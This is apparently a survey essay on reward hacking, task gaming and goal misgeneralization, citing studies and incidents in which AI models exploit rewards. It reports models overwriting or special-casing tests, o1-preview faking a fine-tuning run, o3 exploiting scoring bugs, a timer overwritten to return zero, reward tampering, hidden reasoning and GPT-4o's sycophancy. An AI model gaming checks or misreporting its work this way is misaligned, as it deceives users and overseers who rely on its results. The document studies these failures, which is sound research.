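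The traffic task shows one such transition. Smaller networks let the self-driving cars merge onto the highway, slightly slowing everyone else. Larger networks stopped the cars on the ramp, which raised the average speed but lengthened the average commute. Pan and colleagues wrote that such transitions come with "little prior warning", and that extrapolating from earlier trends would miss them. They tested several simple detectors, and each did little better than chance, or worse, on at least one task.

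Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, give reason to revise the point about warning. They trained language models on programming problems, with an incomplete set of tests as the proxy and a complete set as the true measure. The pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86, while the pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12.

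Throughout training, Beigi and colleagues also asked the model whether solutions it had been given or had written were correct, whether the tests would accept them and, if a wrong solution would pass, why. The model first became better at judging correctness, then at predicting test results, then at explaining the tests' gaps. All three abilities improved before cheating became frequent, and the scores predicted later cheating even when little was visible.

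Questioning the model gave a warning that wouldn't have shown in the reward. The comparison with the 2022 experiments is loose, because Pan and colleagues mostly varied network size, while Beigi and colleagues followed models through training. Beigi and colleagues had also planted the weaknesses in the tests.

Capability may also be only part of the explanation. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) trained two small language models that had permission to alter their own coding tests. Both tried to cheat at first and failed, turned to honest solutions, and later went back to cheating with more success. On easier problems, Phi-4-mini kept finding honest solutions and never went back to cheating, but the other model, which solved fewer problems, did. When the researchers limited how many correct solutions counted in each training step, cheating returned sooner. They conclude that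 the return to cheating depends on how scarce honest reward is, which fits the earlier case of the Minecraft agent that ignored a glitch once it could craft real tools.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give a theoretical argument for why moderate capability can be safe. They describe conditions under which virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes leads to catastrophe if the agent is capable enough. Under the same conditions, an agent with the right limits on its capability produces valuable results. They add that most known examples of reward hacking are benign.

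Pan and colleagues also checked whether the drops occurred only because their proxies were poor from the outset. This was mostly not the reason, since proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated even in some of the cases that failed. But average speed, used as a proxy for commute time, was negatively correlated with the true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues found a positive correlation for the same kind of proxy. Pan and colleagues measured correlation over whole runs of trained agents, while Laidlaw and colleagues measured it over individual states and actions under human-like driving. A designer can therefore change whether a proxy counts as correlated with the true reward by changing the base policy, and the definition doesn't say which base policy is right.

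### Loopholes, intentions and other agents

Neither definition depends on how the agent earned its reward. A robot that cleans only the attic because it was told to has exploited nothing, yet [1, 0, 0] is hackable. Conversely, an agent that uses a blatant trick isn't hacking under the correlation-based definition if it still does better than the base policy. Pan and colleagues found a similar case in Riverraid when they rewarded a plane for surviving without shooting. They don't count this proxy as misaligned, because larger networks generally did better on both rewards, but some agents had found a bug that stopped the plane at the start of the level.

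In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training a search agent, the agent earned points for searching often, for citations that looked grounded and for using the right format. Between steps 500 and 1,000, its reward rose to about 0.50 while its rate of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8 to 19.9 percent. The account calls this reward hacking, but also says that the model optimized "exactly what we told it to, just not what we meant". These figures alone don't establish whether the agent gamed its reward or faithfully optimized a badly specified one.

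Both definitions also take the true reward as given, although people can disagree about it. In the insulin task, Pan and colleagues trained an agent to reduce health risk and took the cost of treatment as the true reward, from the viewpoint of a patient with little money. Larger networks lowered the risk but used more insulin, and at $0.32 a unit the extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits at $1,350 each. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulated task with health as the true reward and a proxy that prioritized saving money on insulin. An agent that protects a patient's health at great expense is therefore a failure in the earlier paper and close to the ideal in the later one, because the papers apply the same mathematics to different people's wishes.

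In experiments, someone has to write down the true reward, which makes it another proxy. For their language-model test, Laidlaw and colleagues used a larger reward model as the "true" reward and a smaller one as the proxy. They did not train a policy on the larger model for comparison, because they found that a policy could hack it too with enough optimization.

Both definitions are also limited because they hold the environment fixed, while many exploits depend on a faulty simulator. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* offers a parallel definition for these cases, keeping the reward fixed and varying the rules of the environment. A pair of environments is exploitable if some policy beats another in one environment and loses to it in the other. Any such case can be restated as reward hacking with a suitably chosen second reward, but not every case of reward hacking can be restated in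 terms of a second environment.

Assuming a fixed environment is an even bigger problem when there are several agents, because each agent is part of the others' environment. In the example of the five boats, if each takes 10 of the lake's 100 tonnes of fish, the remaining 50 double and the lake recovers. If each takes 20, the lake is empty after a month. If each owner wants the largest possible catch for their own boat and rewards it for exactly that, the proxy and the true reward are identical for every boat. No boat then has a hackable pair of rewards, but the fish still disappear.

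The correlation-based definition can wrongly classify this case as hacking. If the five boats start from a base policy of restraint and all begin optimizing at once, each boat has a perfectly correlated reward but ends with a lower return than before. This looks like hacking only because the other four boats' behavior has changed the environment in which the base policy did well. One could instead define the true reward as the total catch of all five boats, making each boat's own catch a hackable proxy. But that treats each boat's reward as a flawed attempt to specify the total catch, which its owner never aimed to maximize.

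## Exploiting a training reward, cheating on a stated task, and learning the wrong goal

The points the CoastRunners boat collected by circling its lagoon were also the reward that trained it. Language models often cheat when no such reward is involved. METR, which tests new AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to speed up a script for fine-tuning (further training) an existing model, without changing what the script did. After a few failed attempts, o1-preview changed the script so that it copied a reference model and added random noise, to look as if training had taken place. People call this reward hacking too, although METR's scores were never used to train the model.

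### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay that discusses the o1-preview case, argues that the term now covers two phenomena. One is reward exploitation, in which a model trained on a reward function R learns to score highly by a strategy that its developers would have preferred R not to reward. The boat and the flipped Lego brick are examples. The model does well on R but badly on the true reward, R′. Reward exploitation is therefore a relation between a trained model, R and R′, so diagnosing it requires knowing how the model was trained.

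Task gaming means cheating on a task that somebody has stated to the model in words. A model may overwrite the tests for its code, or insert "this response deserves a high score" into a text that another model will grade. Because task gaming is a kind of behaviour, someone who reads the transcript and knows what the user wanted can recognise it without any information about training.

Reward exploitation and task gaming share a name because in both cases the model does well on a proxy but fails to do what was intended. In reward exploitation, the proxy is the training reward and the intention is the developers'. In task gaming, the proxy is usually a check the model knows about, such as a set of tests, and the intention is the user's. The two often coincide, because a training environment that rewards passing tests can reinforce overwriting them. The ambiguity mattered less for older agents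 such as the boat, which couldn't be given instructions in words and had no task apart from their reward.

There is a case for keeping one label. If a model exploits a leaky scoring script in a coding exercise, it would be odd if the engineer who wrote the exercise had to find out whether the scores were used in training before she could call this gaming. But a single label works badly when there is no score. If a user asks a model to debug a program without cheating and it deletes the failing test, it has disobeyed the request, not satisfied it to the letter. This counts as specification gaming only if we treat the tests as part of the specified objective.

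### One without the other

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, is one of the essay's examples of reward exploitation without task gaming. Developers often train a language model against a preference model, which predicts what answers people will like. If the preference model scores flattery higher than the developers intended, the language model learns to flatter. More trivially, if the preference model overrates the word "genuinely", the language model learns to overuse it. If training penalizes written reasoning that a monitor flags as suspicious, the model may also learn to write reasoning that hides what it is doing.

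Researchers classify sycophancy in different ways, though. *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* groups it with code written to pass incorrect tests, as misbehaviour that flawed training signals reinforce. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues list it as a form of specification gaming in deployment. Both descriptions could fit the same flattering answer, since the first concerns where the habit came from and the second concerns its effect on a user who wanted an honest opinion. The overused word is a clearer example because it doesn't cheat anyone.

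Task gaming can also arise when training reinforces only honest results. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and Gillioz gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, coding problems in which one of the test cases was wrong. To pass every test, the model had to write a special exception for the wrong one. The researchers collected solutions using a prompt that encouraged such exceptions, and the model cheated 28 percent of the time. They discarded the cheating solutions, using an automated judge and manual checks, and kept 146 honest ones. They then removed the encouragement to cheat from the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the honest solutions.

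The fine-tuned model cheated significantly more often than the original on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers left the encouraging prompt in the training data, the model learned to cheat less, as one would expect from training on honest examples.

The likely cause is the reasoning that accompanied the honest solutions. The model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32 percent, and noted that one was wrong in 20 percent. In one trace, from a task to find the smallest of three numbers, the model considered building a workaround for the faulty test but then wrote the correct function. Training on such examples seems to have reinforced thinking about the tests along with the honest answers. Commenters suggested training on the answers alone to check this, and the researchers agreed that the experiment would be valuable.

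The same data made GPT-4o cheat more but GPT-4.1 cheat less, apparently because GPT-4.1 already cheated often. Azarbal and Gillioz think this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why frontier models cheat today. Still, it shows that a model can cheat without having been rewarded for cheating, contrary to a common inference.

Descriptions of cheating alone can have a similar effect. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models at Anthropic on invented documents that claimed Claude, its model, often reward hacks, but that contained no demonstrations. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent, while documents claiming that Claude never reward hacks lowered it to 3.5 percent. The results were preliminary, the volume of documents was unusually large, and some of the criteria were vague, such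 as whether an answer used pretentious language. More realistic training afterwards removed most of the worst effects, though some weaker ones remained.

"Confusion around the term reward hacking" rejects as unhelpfully broad the idea that every kind of training has an implicit reward. That idea would save the inference, because training on misleading documents would then also count as a flawed reward. But it would make reward exploitation the cause of any bad behaviour that a model learns, and the term would no longer help an engineer find the source of the problem.

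### Cheating in tests of language models

*Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published in June 2025 by Von Arx, Chan and Barnes of METR, reports that models, especially OpenAI's o3, exploited bugs in METR's scoring code or subverted the task setup to get impossibly high scores. When asked, the models showed that they knew users did not want this, and they disavowed such strategies. The boat, by contrast, had no way of knowing that anyone wanted it to finish a race. Misunderstanding is therefore a poor explanation of the newer cases, although we can't tell from the models' answers what led them to cheat.

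*Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-Like Behavior in LLMs* separately tested five models on scenarios adapted from METR and Palisade Research. Of these models, o3 again cheated most, and it often cheated even when instructed not to.

METR noted that the models it tested received no reward for their scores. It took the cheating as evidence that they had learned in training to cheat for reward and had carried the habit over to similar tasks. This is plausible, but METR tested finished models and did not examine their training. In the comments on "Confusion around the term reward hacking", its author replied that other causes could also explain such cheating. For example, a model might learn persistence from well-designed rewards and then persist by cheating when a task is too hard.

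Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning. In one of their eight settings, a model must complete several tasks described in text files, one of which is empty. The prompt includes a note that the scoring code only loosely checks that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring code and invented a summary of the missing article. In another setting, a sales assistant that is short of its quota can meet it by recording invalid sales.

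The researchers tested four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was developed from the first with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The second model gamed the specification more often in every pair, with relative increases of 32 to 170 percent. On average, the rate rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and by 43 percent in the others.

These figures measure task gaming, since nobody trained the models on the eight settings. The larger increase in coding would make sense if training had reinforced similar cheats, because coding is a common subject of this kind of training. But Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the gaming comes from reinforced cheats and how much from the general style of reasoning that such training produces. Differences in ability also complicate the comparison, because some of the earlier models struggled with the more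 complex settings, and a model that can't make progress on a task has no opportunity to cheat on it.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models longer jobs that they could do honestly or by taking shortcuts. One job was to search a 50-megabyte log for certain records, which takes about eight steps. In one run, o3 looked around the folder, found an index file that the instructions did not mention, and copied the answers from it in two steps. Thaman counts this as an exploit, although a user who only wanted the records might have been satisfied. Exploit rates ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

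The benchmark also compares DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which have the same architecture and the same pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek then trained V3 mainly on examples of good answers and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning. V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6 percent of cases and R1-Zero in 13.9 percent, with a similar gap in each of the four families of tasks.

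This is strong evidence that the later training matters, but Thaman notes that the models differ in all of that training, so reinforcement learning may not account for the whole gap. V3's low rate may be partly due to the examples of good answers, which R1-Zero did not get. As with the other studies of finished models, the benchmark measures task gaming, not whether shortcuts ever earned reward during DeepSeek's training.

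When Thaman made the tasks harder but left the shortcuts unchanged, exploit rates rose in all 13 models. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0 to 1.8 percent, though that increase is too small to be significant by itself. The pattern fits Wu and Tang's finding that cheating returns when reward for honest work is scarce. Stricter checks and restricted file access cut the average exploit rate from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, with almost no loss of successful work.

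Of the exploits where Thaman could read the model's reasoning, 72 percent came with an explicit justification, often that the shortcut was more efficient. This seems slightly at odds with METR's finding that models disavow cheating when asked. Perhaps they don't treat a shortcut as cheating until someone asks whether it is.

### Training on a flawed reward

To observe reward exploitation directly, researchers need to control the training and know both the observed reward, which the agent receives, and the hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. Çağatan and Zhao (2026) did this in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* with text versions of the AI Safety Gridworlds, a set of small games from 2017. Some of these games have both rewards. In Boat Race, for example, the agent is supposed to do laps of a track, but it receives the observed reward for crossing arrow tiles in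 the right direction.

Çağatan and Zhao trained four sizes of the Qwen2.5 language model, from 1.5 billion to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, all four scored near the bottom on both the observed and hidden rewards. After training, the models stepped back and forth over a single arrow tile. The two largest reached an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, while completing laps would have earned a hidden reward of about 50. The largest model's run ended before training had fully converged. This is reward exploitation in the strict sense, because the trained model, the flawed reward and the true reward are all known.

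Completing laps would have earned about as much reward as the loop. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without any training on the game and earned an observed reward of 24. Çağatan and Zhao attribute the small models' behavior to a failure to explore, because these models found the loop immediately and training reinforced it before they had ever tried a lap. Larger models, prompts that encouraged exploration and finer-grained credit for individual steps did not solve the problem in the games where the researchers tried them.

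They also tested Qwen3-235B-Thinking and three other large models on the games, without training them, and described the results as specification gaming. That description is harder to accept because the prompts listed the grid and the available moves but no goal or reward, so the models had neither a stated task to cheat on nor a training reward to exploit. In Boat Race, all four models scored higher on the hidden reward than on the observed one, the opposite of what one would expect from gaming.

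In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut goes unpunished if no supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini's observed reward did exceed its hidden reward there, as expected, by 28 to 13. But the models took the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, which suggests that they hadn't learned the rule.

To address the possible objection that their prompts were too vague, Çağatan and Zhao told one model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9 to 22. They rightly stress that it still did much worse than Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which scored 48 without being told the goal. But a gain of 31 points from one instruction suggests that much of the original shortfall did not come from gaming.

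### Whether models pursue reward itself

A model can exploit its reward, in the sense used so far, without knowing that the reward exists. Wanting reward for its own sake is different, and the researcher Alex Turner argues that nobody has found a model that does. In a 2022 essay, he argued that reward is not what a trained system tries to get. On this view, reward is a tool that training uses to strengthen whatever computations came before it, much as a carver uses a chisel to shape wood.

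When language models began to cheat on tests, many readers took this as evidence against Turner's claim that reward is not the optimization target. His reply, *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target*, separates two behaviours that Amodei and colleagues had both called reward hacking. In reward optimization, a system tries to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for instance by overwriting its reward function. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended solution that scores well, such as writing the expected test results directly into its code. Turner thinks that the behaviour observed so far is almost entirely specification gaming.

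Turner's main evidence comes from *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), an experiment in which Anthropic researchers gradually nudged Claude towards tampering with its own reward function. By his count, Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials, even though the reward function was obviously broken.

This is good evidence that the model had little tendency to tamper, but tampering is only one way to pursue reward. A model could also choose ordinary actions because they lead to reward. Turner concedes that nobody knows how to test for this reliably, since different motives can produce the same behaviour. Written reasoning doesn't reliably show the motive either, because a model that writes "to get higher reward" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or repeating a phrase from text about AI.

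Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models are trained on text about AI systems that chase reward and may come to see themselves as such systems. Hu and colleagues' experiment offers some support for this. In their largest model, training on the documents about reward hacking raised the share of answers that included reasoning about maximizing reward from 0.5 to 7.3 percent. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer unless somebody deliberately trains one.

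The commenters on his essay mostly accepted that current models don't behave like pure reward optimizers, but several doubted that the difference matters much. One suggested that models like o3 try to "solve the task" in a sense closer to reward than to what people intend, since it can include tampering with test code. If that trend continues, reinforcement learning could become unsafe for much the same reasons as pure reward optimization. Another asked how anyone's plans should change, given that a deployed model usually has no reward signal to overwrite. The answer was that protecting the reward function becomes far more important if a model does pursue reward, and that future models may keep learning after release. A third commenter found it plausible that AI systems would care about literal reward, because many people would stimulate their own pleasure centres if they reliably could.

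Another commenter raised a hard-to-classify case in which a model that had to reduce a program's running time overwrote the timer to return zero. This looks like reward tampering, but it could also be described as gaming a request for a low reading. Someone suggested in reply that the timer be treated as an input to the reward function, like a camera, which would put the case outside reward optimization in Turner's sense. That seems reasonable, although it means that a model can interfere drastically with its own evaluation and still count as merely gaming the specification.

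Reward exploitation and task gaming may be harder to keep apart if models care about reward. A model that did, and could work out how its trainers assign reward, might treat high reward as the task and flatter a user because flattery is an easy way to succeed. Its sycophancy would then be very close to task gaming. "Confusion around the term reward hacking" accepts this but argues against merging the two terms now, because that would assume something about models that nobody has yet confirmed.

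### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, unlike reward exploitation, the reward contains no mistake. Di Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end during training. When the researchers then moved it to random places, the agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level.

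In the training levels, "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" led to the same behaviour, so an agent with either goal earned the same reward. When the researchers varied the training levels more, the agent was more likely to learn to pursue the coin.

Success rates can conceal this kind of failure, because an agent that doesn't care about coins will still pick up those in its way. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of levels where it was placed at random, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50 percent. The standard agent's rate is therefore little evidence that it had partly learned to prefer coins. The researchers thought the small difference could come from better avoidance of monsters and lava.

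One can distinguish learning the wrong goal from reward exploitation by checking how the bad behaviour scores on the training reward. The boat's circling scores highly on the reward that trained it, while an agent that runs past the coin earns nothing. The coin agent's reward function is already correct, so revising it would not help.

Azarbal and Gillioz's cheating model falls somewhere in between. The judge that selected its training examples would have rejected its cheating, just as CoinRun gives no reward for missing the coin. But the model's training and test problems came from the same source, unlike CoinRun's levels. A model that cheats because it learned persistence from sound rewards would be much closer to the CoinRun failure. An outside tester who sees only the finished model usually cannot tell which of these happened.

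Goal misgeneralization can lead an agent to exhaust a renewable resource even when no other agent is competing for it. Shah and colleagues built a small world in which an agent earns reward for chopping trees, and trees grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best policy is to chop sparingly when trees are scarce. At first the agent was so unskilled that getting better at chopping always increased its reward, so its experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". As its skill improved, it cut down every tree in most copies of the world, and its reward stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to chop sustainably.

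Shah and colleagues interpret this as a misgeneralized goal, although another reading is that the agent had not yet learned how trees grow. The agent eventually recovered under the same reward, so the reward function was evidently not the cause. In other runs, where trees could not return once they were all gone, the agent still drove them to extinction.

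## Faithful pursuit of a badly chosen objective

The tree-chopping agent eventually learned to chop sparingly because its reward favoured a living forest. If the reward had counted only the trees felled this month, clearing the forest would have been the best policy under that reward, and more training would only have made the agent clear it faster.

In faithful optimization of a harmful objective, the system does what the objective plainly specifies, by ordinary means, and the harm comes from the choice of objective. The system exploits no loophole, so the third condition for specification gaming is not met. Sometimes the second condition is not met either, because the owner gets exactly the intended outcome and other people are harmed.

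An objective can be badly chosen in at least three ways. Someone may enter it incorrectly, so that it differs from what anyone intended. An organization may pick a proxy and then treat it as the real target. Or the owner may fully intend an objective that harms others.

### A flipped sign

Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, describe a training run that went wrong overnight. As with the robot hand, they trained a reward model, r, on people's comparisons, this time of pieces of text. They then adjusted a language model so that its text earned a high value of

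r − β × KL

The KL term measures how far the model's writing has drifted from that of the original pretrained model, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting. The penalty keeps the text close to natural language.

While reorganizing their code, the researchers introduced a bug that flipped the sign of the reward. This would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the penalty. The result was a model that sought low ratings while still writing natural text. (Presumably the first flip reversed the whole sum and the second turned the penalty the right way round again.) In effect, training maximized

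−r − β × KL

The raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text. The model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only when the run had finished. They suggest a safeguard like Toyota's Andon cord that would let any rater stop a training run that was going wrong.

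*Goal Misgeneralisation*, a copy of Krakovna's list of gaming examples, includes this accident under the name "Negative sentiment". The accident fits the list's definition, but it fits less easily with the rule in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that entries must be clear hacks, because training rewarded text that raters would hate and the model wrote it. The entry also gives the misspecified goal as generating coherent text that maximizes positive human feedback, but that was the goal before the bug, and the model failed completely at it.

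The flipped Lego brick also began with a coding mistake, but its reward wrongly counted a flip as progress. Ziegler and colleagues' reward model, by contrast, had to be fairly accurate for the accident to happen, because a language model can't reliably find the text people like least without a good measure of what they like. A better reward model would probably have made the output worse. The correlation-based definition of reward hacking also excludes a reversed reward.

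### Predicting cost instead of need

A badly chosen proxy can stay in use for years because it passes the usual checks, whereas a wrong sign is easy to recognise once somebody looks. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply tools of this type to roughly 200 million people a year.

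The algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex health needs, but it was trained to predict the total cost of each patient's care in the following year. Its inputs came from insurance claims and excluded race. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of predicted cost qualified for the programme automatically, and the software referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

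Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, 26.3 percent more than the 3.8 among White patients with the same score. They also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the gap disappeared. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

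The algorithm predicted costs reasonably well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the figures were also close among patients with the highest scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to problems in how the health system treats Black patients, including low trust and doctors' biases. Because less was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, an accurate prediction of cost would underestimate Black patients' need.

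The case counts as faithful optimization because someone looking for an exploit would compare the predictions with the costs and find that they agreed. A more accurate cost predictor would not have closed the gap in health. Human review did little to close it either. Of the patients doctors enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that enrolled patients at random within each band of scores.

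To see how much the label mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors in the same way but on different labels. The table shows the patients each one placed in the top 3 percent.

| What the algorithm predicted | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
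| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three predictors worked reasonably well on all the outcomes, which helps explain why nobody had noticed that the choice between them mattered. Predicting illness captured somewhat less of the total cost but nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3,695,943 patients. At equal risk scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues then worked with the company on a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process. The excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent. This is strong evidence that the fault lay in the label, although the figure measures who would get priority for care, not whether anyone became healthier.

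Finding such a fault may take far less data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the AEquity method could identify the less biased label in this case from 1,024 patient records, about 3 percent of those available. But the method was choosing among three labels people had already proposed, so someone still had to think of measuring illness.

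### Objectives that their owners mean

It isn't entirely clear that cost was a mistake. Obermeyer and colleagues call it a reasonable choice, because the care programmes exist partly to save money. A health system that cared only about its spending might look at the original algorithm and see nothing to repair. (Even then, avoidable cost might have been a better label, since the programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies and actually increase some other kinds of spending.)

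Whether the algorithm failed therefore depends on whose objective one uses to judge it. In *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020) give the algorithm's designer a private objective and the policymaker a social welfare function, which ranks outcomes for society as a whole. An algorithm can do very well by the designer's objective and badly by the policymaker's.

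*A misalignment taxonomy* includes this possibility under "human misalignment". Most failures in the taxonomy are technical, meaning they can occur even if everyone fully endorses the developers' intended goal. In human misalignment, the fault is in the goal itself, which may be morally wrong, not endorsed by the reader, or not democratically chosen. These standards can conflict, since a majority can vote for something cruel.

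Some people count such cases as outer misalignment, along with mistakes by human graders and other flaws in the training signal. The taxonomy separates them by distinguishing the objective in the code, the goal the developer intended, and the goal the developer should have had. This seems right for practical purposes, because an engineer who hears that a system is outer-misaligned will probably look for errors in the reward function, and in these cases there may be none.

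Suppose the lake owner who asked for the largest possible catch has a lease that ends this month. The owner is delighted with the empty lake, although it leaves nothing for the village that would have fished there next year. The objective matches the owner's wishes, so this isn't specification gaming, even under the broad definitions that don't require a loophole.

A model can also faithfully optimize an objective that someone made harmful on purpose. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) describes how researchers reversed the toxicity penalty in a drug-design model to demonstrate the risk of misuse. The reversal resembles Ziegler and colleagues' accident, but these researchers knew what the new objective would produce.

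### Flattery and the GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The case is hard to classify because the model could have been exploiting users' approval or delivering exactly what approval measures.

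OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and says the company will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and that the weights on these signals shape the result. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

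There is a good argument that the model exploited approval ratings. OpenAI wanted a thumbs-up to indicate that an answer was useful. Its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy, so OpenAI had documented the outcome it intended. Flattery earns a thumbs-up without making the answer useful, much as the robot hand earned its raters' approval without holding anything.

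But the robot hand's raters were mistaken about what they saw, whereas people who press thumbs-up on a flattering answer may simply like it. In small-scale tests before the launch, users who tried the new version seemed to like it. If an objective rewards answers that people like, and a model produces such answers, it is hard to identify a loophole.

Much depends on what the users believed, and a thumbs-up doesn't record that. A user who asks whether a business plan is sound, and approves of the praise because it seems honest, has been misled in the same way as the robot hand's raters. But a user who knows the praise is exaggerated and enjoys it anyway has received what the button measures.

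A model can also exploit its reward without pleasing anybody, because preference models make errors in predicting what people will like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares preference models' choices with people's on pairs of answers that differ in a single feature. On average, the features it studied correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with people's. A model that learns to use such features exploits a faulty prediction of approval. If people also prefer the flattering answer, the prediction is correct, and any fault lies in using approval as the target.

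OpenAI's user tests are only weak evidence for the latter, because they compared whole versions of the model, and the update also changed how it handled memory and recent information. Users might have liked the new version for those changes and put up with the flattery.

Ziegler and colleagues found a similar problem in the same experiments as their sign error. They used 60,000 human judgements to train a model to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. The raters had instructions to penalize inaccuracy and repetition, but not copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from its source 98 percent of the time for the news articles and 71 percent for the posts. Raters still preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 84 percent of the articles and 96 percent of the posts.

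Copying had an advantage, because a sentence lifted from the source is usually true. The researchers checked 30 summaries of each type and found that 29 of the article summaries and 26 of the post summaries were accurate. But they suspected that raters were mainly checking for copying, which is quick to do. They describe a mismatch between the quality they wanted and what the raters evaluated. The model produced what the raters rewarded, so this too looks more like faithful pursuit of a poor target than a trick.

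On balance, GPT-4o's flattery is also better described as faithful pursuit of a badly chosen objective than as exploitation, at least for users who knew they were being flattered and enjoyed it. OpenAI changed the weights on its reward signals, and the new mixture favoured agreeable answers more than the old one had. *Goal Misgeneralisation* lists sycophancy as gaming, but for earlier models, and it gives their misspecified goal as generating text that resembles the training data. If the people in that data tend to agree with each other, agreeing with users would also be faithful to that goal.

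OpenAI also based its launch decision on the same proxy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users reacted positively. It later called this the wrong decision. Its promise to give more weight to long-term satisfaction is sensible, but people can be satisfied for a long time with an adviser who always agrees with them.

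### When any fixed objective becomes dangerous

The objectives discussed so far had specific flaws that someone could correct. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues make an argument that applies to virtually any fixed objective that scores only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. A deontological objective instead scores actions directly, as when a system learns to imitate what people do. A consequentialist objective can reward an agent for curing cancer even if nobody knows how to do it, but it also leaves every possible method open.

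In their model, a designer has a true reward function r* over outcomes but can give the agent only a proxy, r̂. The agent then learns how its environment works and picks whatever policy earns the most proxy reward. To define a catastrophe, Marklund and colleagues use two reference values:

- The contemporary value, V₀, is the best result one can expect from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless.
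- The primordial value, V̄, is the best result one can expect from a capable agent that maximizes a reward function unrelated to the designer's wishes. This agent might rearrange the world into something nobody would recognise, so V̄ is usually much lower than V₀.

A catastrophe is any performance below a safety threshold, V†, somewhere between the two. Their main theorem gives the least information that the proxy must contain about the true reward for the agent to stay above this threshold:

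I(r*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D

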